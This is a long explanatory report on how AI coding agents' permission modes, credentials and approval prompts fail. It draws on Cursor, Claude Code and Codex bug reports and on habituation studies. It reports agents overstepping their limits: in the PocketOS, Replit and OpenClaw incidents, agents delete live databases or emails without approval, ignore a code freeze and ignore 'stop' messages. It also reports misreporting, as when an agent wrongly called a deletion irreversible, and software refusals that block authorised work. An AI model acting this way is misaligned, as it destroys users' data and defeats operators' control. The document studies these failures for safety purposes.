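*Cursor is in Ask mode even though Agent Mode is selected* describes a problem in a March 2026 version of Cursor. The user had selected Agent mode, but the agent kept replying that it was in Ask mode and couldn't edit. Switching to Ask and back didn't help. Cursor replied that this was a known issue. Changing modes within a chat could leave the model with instructions for a different mode from the one shown on screen.

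A month later, another user reported a switch in the more dangerous direction, in *I can't believe this bug is back again*. The session was in Plan mode, and the user answered a question about the scope of the work. The agent took the answer as approval and asked to switch to Agent mode. Cursor recorded the user's rejection, but then notified the agent that it was now in Agent mode. The user intervened before the agent edited anything. Cursor replied that it was already tracking this class of bug, and described a race between the rejection and the mode update, so the result could depend on which finished first.

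*Cursor IDE Agent chat mode enforcement*, from July, describes the label showing Agent while Cursor refused to write files because the agent was "in ask mode". Cursor couldn't reproduce the problem. When it asked for a screenshot, the person who reported it sent a different error message, so this is the weakest of the reports.

Another user's complaint, *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed*, describes an agent in Plan mode that tried to delete lines from a deployed file despite repeated reminders not to edit. The command failed only because it needed an administrator's password. If the account is accurate, the Plan mode label was correct, but the mode did not stop the agent from running the command in that session.

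### Why asking the agent is not a dependable check

An operator who doubts the label might ask the agent which mode it is in. The agent's answer depends on text the software gave the model, and that text is separate from both the label and the part of the software that allows or refuses actions. The table compares these three in cases already described.

| Case | Label on the screen | What the software told the model | What the software enforced |
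|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's plan mode with bypass available | Plan | To plan without editing | No block on most edits |
| Cursor report, March | Agent | Ask | Not reported |
| Cursor report, July | Agent | Agent, at least once | Ask |

In the first case, an agent that answered "plan mode" would be right, but the operator couldn't tell from that answer whether an edit could go through. In the July case, an agent that repeated what it had read would have answered "Agent" while Cursor was refusing its edits.

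An agent's answer about its own mode isn't an independent reading of the setting, because the operator can change that answer by typing a sentence. Cursor suggested that the March user tell the model, "You are in Agent mode. Edit the files directly." That might get the agent working again, but only by changing the text the model had been given. An agent also can't report a rule that never reached it, as with the Claude Code user's subfolder rules.

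The operator can learn more by having the agent try something harmless. In the Codex discussion, a second user had Codex print the setting that marks the network as disabled and then contact a public website. The setting was on and the connection failed, which was evidence of what Codex enforced. But a test like this covers only one route at one moment. In the same discussion, trusted commands reached GitHub while ordinary ones couldn't, so one failed connection doesn't prove that the agent is offline. Similarly, if a shell command fails to write outside a sandbox, the agent's file tools may still be able to.

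The product's own status report isn't conclusive either. The demo-mode user's diagnostic found no problem, and the Gemini CLI user whose agent deleted a branch had first confirmed that all 14 deny rules were active.

### Changes by update

A display can be accurate and still mislead an operator who learned its meaning under an older version. Claude Code's auto mode went from research preview to default in less than five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March and recorded its general release on 10 July. On 14 August it became the starting mode for new sessions on most subscription plans, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Some users who had already chosen another default saw a one-time prompt asking whether to switch to auto.

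Before version 2.1.302, turning off usage reporting could also make Claude Code start in auto mode instead of Manual when a script ran it. Anthropic explains that these runs didn't fetch certain settings from its servers. Someone who turned off usage reporting for privacy had no reason to expect that this would change what the agent could do without asking.

Updates can tighten permissions too. In *Codex playwright mcp needs approvals in latest update*, a user with full access started getting approval requests for a browser tool after an update. According to the reply, they might come from additional checks on browser tools, which the full-access setting evidently didn't cover.

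The mode can also change within a session. If the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, auto mode pauses and the operator sees prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on, so an operator who means to allow only one command also hands later decisions back to the classifier. Degani's cruise control resumed similarly when he lifted his foot for another reason.

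### Changes by resumption

Reopening an old conversation brings back its text, which can make the session look unchanged. But in Claude Code, the permission mode depends on how the operator reopened the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*. An operator might, for example, leave a conversation in Manual mode with no default in any settings file, on a version that starts new sessions in auto.

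| How the operator reopens the conversation | Mode afterwards |
|---|---|
| With the "continue" option in a terminal | Manual |
| By choosing it from the list of saved sessions at launch | Auto |
| By switching to it from inside a session in bypass-permissions mode | Bypass-permissions |

In all three cases the operator sees the same messages, including earlier prompts in which the agent asked before acting. The status bar shows the new mode, but the conversation above it took place under the old one. If a default mode from a settings file takes effect, even the "continue" option uses that mode instead of Manual.

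Bypass-permissions mode has the opposite rule. When an operator continues a session that ended in this mode from a terminal, the session doesn't return to the mode unless the operator enables it again. But a background session started in this mode stays in it, even if Claude Code's supervising process restarts the session. An operator who knows only the first rule could assume that a restart had removed the bypass.

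Codex has a simpler policy. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.125*, reports that a thread resumed through Codex's programming interface keeps the permission profile it started with. This is easier to predict, but old permissions can outlast the reason for them. *Cursor cli* describes this drawback in Cursor's command-line program. A user asked a question in Ask mode, resumed the thread to have the answer written to a file, and found the agent still unable to write. A second user approved a plan and let the agent start work, but resuming put the session back in Plan mode. Cursor confirmed the bug.

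Those two users lost only time, because the saved modes were restrictive. If the program had saved a permissive mode, an agent could have acted without asking in a session the operator believed was new.

### Changes by inheritance

An agent can start sub-agents to do parts of a task. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude Code's software, sub-agents inherit the main agent's permission mode if it is bypass-permissions, accept-edits or auto, and the programmer can't override this for individual sub-agents. A team that writes a stricter mode into a sub-agent's definition may therefore wrongly believe that Claude Code enforces it.

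Documentation can also be wrong. In June 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* examined a feature that starts many sub-agents for one job. Anthropic's documentation stated that these sub-agents always ran in accept-edits mode, whatever the session's mode. PromptArmor found that on version 2.1.168 the sub-agents took the session's mode, including bypass-permissions. Studying the documentation would therefore have made an operator both more confident and more mistaken about what the sub-agents were permitted to do. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, so it has an interest in finding such faults, but its claim was easy to check because it named the version and quoted the sentence from the documentation.

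### When the software blocks authorised work

In 3 of Yan's episodes, the software refused something the person had clearly authorised and offered no way forward. The Codex users who tried to delete cache folders and single files had checked the exact targets beforehand, but Codex blocked the commands before they started. The only reason it gave was "blocked by policy", without naming the rule, and it couldn't ask for approval because the users had set approval to "never".

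In the third episode, the user had agreed to let another task carry out a review. Codex rejected this consent because it came through that task's output rather than directly from the user. Such caution is reasonable, since Codex could mistake hostile text for consent. But Codex kept the denial only in memory, and the user couldn't retrieve it afterwards.

These refusals do no direct damage, but they waste time and can lead people to loosen their settings. The Cursor user from March had to start a new chat and lost the context of the old one. In the Codex discussion, the user whose network test failed asked if there was a workaround other than full access, which they didn't want to grant. If the broadest permission is the only one that seems to work, some operators will presumably choose it and leave it on after the original task is finished.

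Claude Code usually handles a refusal better. When its classifier blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the operator and adds the action to a list from which the operator can approve a retry. The agent also receives a reason, which in most sessions names the rule. But sometimes the check produces no usable verdict, for example because the software can't read the classifier's response. Claude Code then blocks the action without notifying the operator or adding it to the list, even though the cause of these blocks is the hardest to guess.

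### Remedies

The July Cursor user asked for the label, the model's instructions and the check on the agent's tools to read the same stored mode. If Cursor's explanation is right, this would have prevented the March mismatch, because the model would have received instructions for the mode shown on the screen.

Software that stores several copies of a setting has to keep them consistent. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs in which people use them, lets an agent change its own mode and then notify the program. If the notification is lost, the program will presumably display the old mode. Codex had a related internal problem. According to Bolin's entry in *Commit Graph* (2026), a log of changes to Codex, converting permissions to an older format and back could lose detail about file access. Codex now passes the finished permission profile directly.

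A shared value fixes only disagreements about which mode is on. In Claude Code's plan mode with bypass available, the label and the model's instructions already agree, but the operator still needs to know what "plan" blocks in this session. The display therefore has to reflect the launch options as well as the mode's name. A shared value also can't help if a fault stops the software from reading it, as happened with the Gemini CLI deny rules.

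Yan also recommends a safe default when the software can't determine which permissions are in force. In auto mode, Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it.

Refusing blocks legitimate work when the doubt is baseless. In *Codex Browser blocked on Personal Pro*, a user couldn't open any website through Codex because the program couldn't verify an administrator's policy. The user had a personal account and no administrator policy on the computer, and the feature had worked there before. Refusing is still worthwhile for an agent that holds the password to a live database, but less so for one confined to a disposable test copy. A program can also fall back to a stricter mode, as Claude Code does by starting in Manual when auto isn't available. This keeps an attended session usable, provided the operator can see that the mode has changed.

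Yan also proposes that the display show which component enforces a limit, what the limit covers, and what can switch it off. In the second of the two terminals, the status bar could show "Plan (instruction only, edits not blocked)". In the demo-mode case, it could show that the project's hooks were off. Such labels address the largest group of Yan's episodes, the 17 in which the control worked but operators could not see what it covered. The labels also take up space and require more effort to read, and Yan offers them as requirements to test.

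A list of active rules doesn't show which ones are enforced, because a loaded rule may never run. Yan therefore also calls for a visible record that a check took place when the agent acted. The Gemini CLI agent deleted a branch twice. This record couldn't have prevented the first deletion, but it would have had no entry for the deny rule, so the operator would have known before the second deletion that the rule wasn't working.

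## Mistaking a live system for a test copy

A workspace with an accurate name can still give no protection. When an agent in a folder called "staging" sends a request to a cloud provider, the provider's server receives a credential, a command and usually an identifier for the resource to change. The server checks whether the credential permits the command. The folder's name doesn't affect this check because it isn't part of the request.

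An agent can therefore change anything its available credentials give it access to, whether or not the task requires those credentials. Suppose the test window in the two-windows example holds the password to the test copy, but a colleague's old script in the same project contains the password to the live database. The agent in the test window can delete the order history. The operator could work there for a year without noticing the risk, because nothing goes wrong until the agent reads the script.

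A stray credential is only one way this can happen. Sometimes the test and live names lead to the same database, and sometimes a command contains the wrong address.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, and it kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. An agent deleted its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cursor*, a list of incidents involving that product. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives this sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

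1. An agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. Without asking, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
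4. It sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The request contained the token and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. That is plausible, but a model wrote the explanation afterward, and it isn't a record of how the agent chose the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution for the same reason. The agent also quoted a rule against unrequested destructive commands. As quoted, the rule covers commands in git, a version-control program,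 so it didn't clearly apply to a request sent to Railway. The rule was also only an instruction to the model, and the software didn't enforce it.

Crane's own error was believing that the token could only manage domains. He writes that PocketOS would never have stored it had anyone known it could delete live data. This was a mistake rather than a slip, because nobody at PocketOS had known what the token could do and then forgotten. Crane correctly believed that the agent was working in staging, so a large "staging" label wouldn't have helped.

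Railway carried out the request at once. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the company's reply and confirms that the API deleted volumes immediately, while anyone who deleted one through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. An operator who had learned about deletion from the website would have wrongly expected the API to allow the same 48 hours. Another customer had lost a volume through the API eleven days before PocketOS did. In the discussion of that earlier loss, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee pointed out that the API's documentation warned of permanent deletion.

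Crane and Railway agree on those facts but disagree about the tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over everything. Abdelwahab says that customers could already create tokens limited to a single project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

Both may have a point. The narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where they work more than what they can do there. A token for managing the live service's domains needs access to the live environment, so one confined to that environment might still have been able to delete the volume. Crane needed a limit on the type of action. Abdelwahab mentions such limits only for outside apps that a user has authorised to act for them.

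Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane understood that Railway stored them in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies offsite for disasters. Railway eventually recovered the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether it could. He had restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect cars.

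Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He doesn't say which run mode the agent was in, so we can't tell from his account whether Cursor failed to show a prompt or the settings didn't require one.

### A live database in the place of a scratch copy

Three months later, another agent gave a tool the wrong address. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands by itself. The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. One Prisma command compares versions of that structure using a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's, so Prisma emptied the live database.

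The reset affected all 22 tables. Two disappeared completely because Prisma rebuilt the database structure from an outdated set of files that didn't include them. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild and refill the site.

The command's name, "migrate diff", suggests a harmless comparison. An operator would have had to know what Prisma does to a shadow database and recognise the live address to catch the error in an approval prompt.

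Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, that losses like this "aren't really agent failures" but failures of the tools. This is partly true here, since the tool erased a database only because a setting identified it as disposable. But the developer had given the agent full rights over the live database without requiring approval for dangerous commands.

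### Replit's shared database

Replit is an online service where people build and publish apps by instructing an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business site SaaStr, complained publicly that Replit's agent had deleted his database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze was an instruction, and it didn't stop the agent from making changes.

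Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which he called "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (SFist, 2025). The way Replit stored data made this possible. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a Replit blog post, explains that an app's development and published versions originally shared one database. Someone could therefore know they were working in development without realizing that every change went to live data.

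The agent told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible, and he seems to have believed it. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Replit later restored the database from a backup.

Replit began separating the development and live databases within days. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the change as a beta release. According to SaaStr, the change restricts the agent to the development database by default, and Replit promised to move existing apps over automatically.

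The separation has limits. According to Replit's documentation, publishing an app applies any changes in the structure of the development database to the production database. If the agent has deleted a column of customer addresses in development, publishing the app can delete the real addresses. An operator can check whether a published app still uses a shared development database by following Replit's instructions, which involve opening two settings pages and comparing the database addresses.

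### The wrong server at GitLab

People made the same error before coding agents existed. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had two database servers in January 2017. The primary served users, and the secondary held a copy in case the primary failed. Their names, db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com, differed by one character.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how heavy load broke the copying between the primary and secondary database servers that evening. To restart it, the engineers had to empty the secondary's data folder and copy everything over again. An engineer emptied the folder and started the copy, but the copying program hung without a useful message. It was waiting for the primary to begin sending data, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's documentation made this clear.

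At about 23:30, an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left files behind and emptied the folder again, this time on the primary (db1) instead of the secondary (db2). The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes were left, according to GitLab's first notice. The secondary was a standby rather than a test copy, but this was still a mode error in the strict sense, because a step that had been correct on db2 earlier that evening destroyed the live data on db1.

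GitLab then found that its backups were missing. The daily backup had been failing because it used the wrong version of the backup program, and the mail system had rejected the emails reporting the failures. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups. The company recovered mainly by luck, because an engineer had copied the live database into staging about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Copying it back took about 18 hours. GitLab still lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

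GitLab's first improvements included changing the prompt, the text a terminal prints before each command, so that engineers could more easily tell servers and environments apart. GitLab preferred this to blocking dangerous commands because it reasoned that a safer delete command would protect against one kind of accident but leave all the other ways of losing data.

GitLab also began taking snapshots of the live database every hour instead of once a day. If an accident is equally likely at any moment, the average loss is half the interval between snapshots, so it fell from 12 hours of data to 30 minutes. GitLab planned to test its backups automatically and assign an owner for them.

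### One log-in for drills and real alerts in Hawaii

Wiley reports that an officer sent Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 using software with one interface and one log-in for both tests and real alerts, while other agencies commonly kept live alerts in a separate program or behind a separate choice at log-in. The confirmation prompt also didn't repeat the alert's text. People in the room learned that the public had received the alert when the officer's phone sounded the alarm.

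A separate log-in would have made it harder to send a real alert by accident, but it probably wouldn't have stopped an officer who believed the missile threat was real. This officer reported believing it was. Wiley left open whether the report was true, but observed that the officer had correctly remembered hearing "This is not a drill". The agency also couldn't withhold the live credentials from officers on duty, because they must be able to send a real warning at any moment.

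### From a toy inbox to a real one

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She knew which inbox it was working on, but mistakenly relied on how it had handled a smaller one.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. She explains in posts reproduced by Willison (2026) that this had worked well on her "toy inbox". Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier parts with a summary to make room, and her instruction disappeared. The agent then began deleting emails in bulk. She sent it four messages from her phone between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, including "Stop don't do anything", but it carried on until she ran to its host computer and shut it down.

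Another user asked Meta's safety director whether she had been testing the agent on purpose. She called it a "rookie mistake" and wrote that she "got overconfident" after weeks of success on the toy inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Those weeks of trials provided evidence about small inboxes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has to compact the conversation after reading 500 emails, and the toy inbox contains 50. The operator could run the trial every day for a month without triggering compaction. Each success would make them more confident without testing whether the instruction survives compaction in an inbox of 10,000.

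The evidence that compaction caused the loss is Yue's own diagnosis. She had also removed the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. Either way, the agent needed access to read emails but not to delete them, because she had only asked for suggestions.

### Safeguards that don't depend on awareness

People will keep making these errors, so there is a strong case for boundaries that hold when the operator is wrong. Abdelwahab's version of the principle is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Crane asks for tokens limited by action, environment and resource, for backups stored away from the original data, and for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his examples of such a confirmation, typing the volume's name, might not be enough, because an agent that can write a deletion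 request can probably also type a name. A text message to a person's phone would be harder for the agent to answer.

Separate credentials keep an agent in the test workspace from reaching live data, even if the operator misunderstands what the workspace contains. They don't help an operator who types into the wrong window. In the two-windows example, each agent has its own password, and the live agent's password gives it access to live data. If that password didn't allow deletion, the agent couldn't delete the data, whatever the operator believed. If the work requires deletion, a delay or a backup can still make the error reversible.

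The table applies this reasoning to the six cases. Its entries are judgements based on the published accounts, except for the failure of Lemkin's code freeze, which actually happened.

| Case | Would probably have prevented or undone the loss | Would probably not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token that could only manage domains, or a delay on API deletions | A label reading "staging" |
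| Prisma shadow database | A database account with no right to delete tables | A delay on deleting whole storage volumes |
| Replit | A separate live database | The stated code freeze |
| GitLab | A recent, tested backup on another machine | Separate credentials, because the repair required access to both servers |
| Hawaii | Approval by a second officer | A separate log-in, if the officer believed the threat |
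| Yue's inbox | Permission to read emails but not delete them | More successful runs on the toy inbox |

Railway has since adopted one of these measures. Deletions through its API now take effect after 48 hours, and it delays the deletion of backups too. The delay helps only if someone notices the loss in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because his whole service had failed, but a company might not miss an archive of old invoices for months. Delaying the deletion of volumes also doesn't protect rows that an agent deletes inside a database using the database password.

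### Who configures and checks the safeguards

These boundaries move the operator's task earlier without removing it. Someone still has to choose the narrow token, keep the live password out of the test project and confirm that the backup works, and that person can also be wrong. PocketOS could have used a narrower token than the one it created, and GitLab's daily backup procedure produced no backups.

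In October 2026, an AI agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of Sweden's version of *The Challenge*, a television competition, a few weeks before release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the programme director blamed a failed backup system. The editors had to recut the season from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", not to AI.

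A safeguard can also add a state that the operator has to keep track of. After Railway introduced its delay, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't working, because the volumes still appeared in Railway's list. The volumes were in the 48-hour waiting period, and meirelon, who had kept repeating the commands, later accepted that the report was wrong. That confusion did no harm, but someone who assumes a volume is safe because it is still on the list could miss the chance to cancel its deletion.

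Some work also has to be done on a live system. GitLab's engineers were repairing one, Hawaii's officers had to be ready to send real warnings, and Yue wanted help with her real inbox. Narrow permissions can reduce the damage from such work, but withholding all access would make the work impossible. Before approving a deletion, an operator needs to see which database or inbox it will affect. That information has to come from the credential and address in the command, because even a correct workspace name may not identify the target.

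## Approval prompts as a signal of risk

An approval prompt asks for the operator's consent to an action and warns that the agent is about to cross a boundary, such as leaving the sandbox or logging in to a live database. Because a click is enough to give consent, an operator can approve the action without noticing the warning, which then has no effect.

Approval prompts become a weaker signal of risk when they often appear for harmless commands. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in an afternoon and 4 of them leave the sandbox. If the product prompts only for those 4, the operator knows before reading a prompt that the command would leave the sandbox. If it prompts for all 200, 98% of the prompts are for commands that stay inside, and the operator has to read every one to find the 4 that don't.

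Most agent products rely on approval prompts to some extent. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found these prompts in 15 of 21 production systems and noted that a single request to reorganise a program's log-in code can trigger dozens of them.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people notice a dangerous approval prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run anything harmful.

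The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automatic reviewer, the classifier behind auto mode, stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, and the remaining numbers can be found by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the reviewer, the testers would have stopped only 6 commands that the reviewer missed. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

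The gap is far too large to be chance, but it may not be as large in real work. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made that product the default. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so some may have approved the command because they correctly believed it couldn't hurt anything. The survey of practitioners found that people are more willing to approve actions in an isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, which would make 13.6% too generous.

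Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may have already had a habit of clicking yes from their daily work, and others may not have understood the command or may not have cared.

The drop from 17% to 5% is better evidence that repetition matters, because the environment was just as artificial at the start as at the end. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and people who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Testers may also have become more confident during the session that nothing in it could do harm.

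Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands either side refused in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Overblocking is unlikely to explain the result, however, because Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' ordinary work.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

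In everyday use, operators approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic reads this as a sign that many operators approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a careful operator would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the requested actions were harmless.

Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the operator refuses, and f the share of harmless requests that the operator refuses. The approval rate is then 1 − hd − (1 − h)f. With invented numbers, two very different operators get the same result:

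- If 3% of requests are harmful and the operator refuses all of those and nothing else, the approval rate is 97%.
- If 0.1% are harmful, and the operator refuses 13.6% of those and 3% of the harmless ones, it is also 97%.

Operators reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, and they concern something the operator probably has an opinion about. But an operator may reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well operators spot danger.

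Many operators have turned off some or all of the prompts. Interactive sessions start in bypass-permissions mode 25% of the time, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules let any Python program run. These users have decided that the prompts aren't worth answering, which can be reasonable in a disposable container, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many of these sessions ran in one.

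*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them. People post such reports when something goes wrong, so the count doesn't show how often automatic approval ends badly.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but operators chose their own mode. Someone working on a production database has good reason to choose manual approval, so the manual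 group may have done riskier work.

### Habituation to security warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings and found that activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply at only the second exposure.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured how this affects behaviour over three weeks. Each weekday, 102 students installed three apps on their own phones from an app store the researchers had secretly built. A screen before each download listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions forbade installing any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting the user's photos, and the students first had to pass a quiz on them.

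At the start, the students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, those who had always seen the same screen rejected 55%. Those whose screen changed at random among 16 designs, half of them animated, still rejected 76%. The students saw only about five of these screens a day, and a coding agent can show more than that in minutes.

None of the forbidden apps did any harm, so the students may have learned that the warnings didn't indicate real danger. The researchers acknowledge this "crying wolf" explanation, but it can't account for the difference between the two groups because it applies to both. An agent operator whose last 300 approvals were harmless has learned the same lesson. The students became more careful again after a day or more without a risky warning.

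People who repeatedly dismiss routine notices can become habituated to a security warning they have never seen. In Vance, Eargle and colleagues' *The Fog of Warnings*, 600 people sorted pictures into cartoons and photographs, dismissing a notice about their score after each one. Most participants saw a security message in place of one notice, after either the first picture or the fifteenth. Those who had already dismissed 14 score notices paid the message less attention and heeded it less often, especially if it looked like the notices. The researchers showed some participants a yellow duck instead to test whether fatigue explained the difference, and concluded that it did not.

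An agent's prompts often share one design, so a request to list a folder looks like a request to delete a database. Changing the design at random might slow habituation, but it wouldn't help the operator judge risk. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over less to warnings that looked different or required a different response. An agent could likewise reserve a distinct design for commands that leave the sandbox, and require the operator to approve them by typing the target's name instead of pressing Enter.

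Some of this research may be unreliable. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 replication of a study on warning habituation that did not reproduce the original data. The replication added a cash incentive and used a different statistical test, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference. If the money made people pay attention, experiments with nothing at stake, including Anthropic's, may overstate habituation.

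### When people write their own rules

If frequent prompts dull attention, asking less often seems likely to help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested two ways of doing so. In the August experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Their assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 went beyond the tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

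Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
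|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, then the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules got the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

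Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the prompt appeared. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only unrequested actions, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

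Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. "Ask" blocks nothing by itself, though it looks like a cautious middle option. This explains why participants still had to make the decisions, but not why they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided every time. Selection explains only part of the difference. People who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, but 60.4% of all unrequested actions in this group, prompted or not, still went ahead. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

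The group with the model suggests that rarer prompts may not restore attention. Seven of its 10 prompts concerned unrequested actions, compared with 7 of 18 when people decided every time, yet its members refused slightly fewer of the unrequested actions. They spent only about two minutes on their decisions, which gave them little time to learn that most prompts concerned such actions.

The actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment, but the result was similar among the 94 participants recruited earlier.

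Asking for approval less often also lets some attacks through. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested attacks on agents under several approval schemes. An attack that split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the software set no limit on the total, because the policy allowed each piece without a prompt. A limit on the total stopped the attack completely.

### What a prompt should state

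A prompt can't warn an operator who doesn't understand it. Zhong and colleagues counted 31 reports in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project, and the prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched for the result. The operator had to work out from the script that it would change one word in one file.

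A short command can be just as hard to judge, because its effect may depend on a program it starts. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests this with pairs of tasks that have the same request and command. The command runs a dangerous tool in one task and a harmless one in the other, so nobody could tell the tasks apart by reading the command. The paper's proposed reviewer runs the command first and judges the effects it observes. It blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions.

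A prompt should therefore describe a command's effect as well as show its text. The table gives an invented example of what the prompt could include when the agent in the live window is about to clear the old records.

| What to state | Example | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
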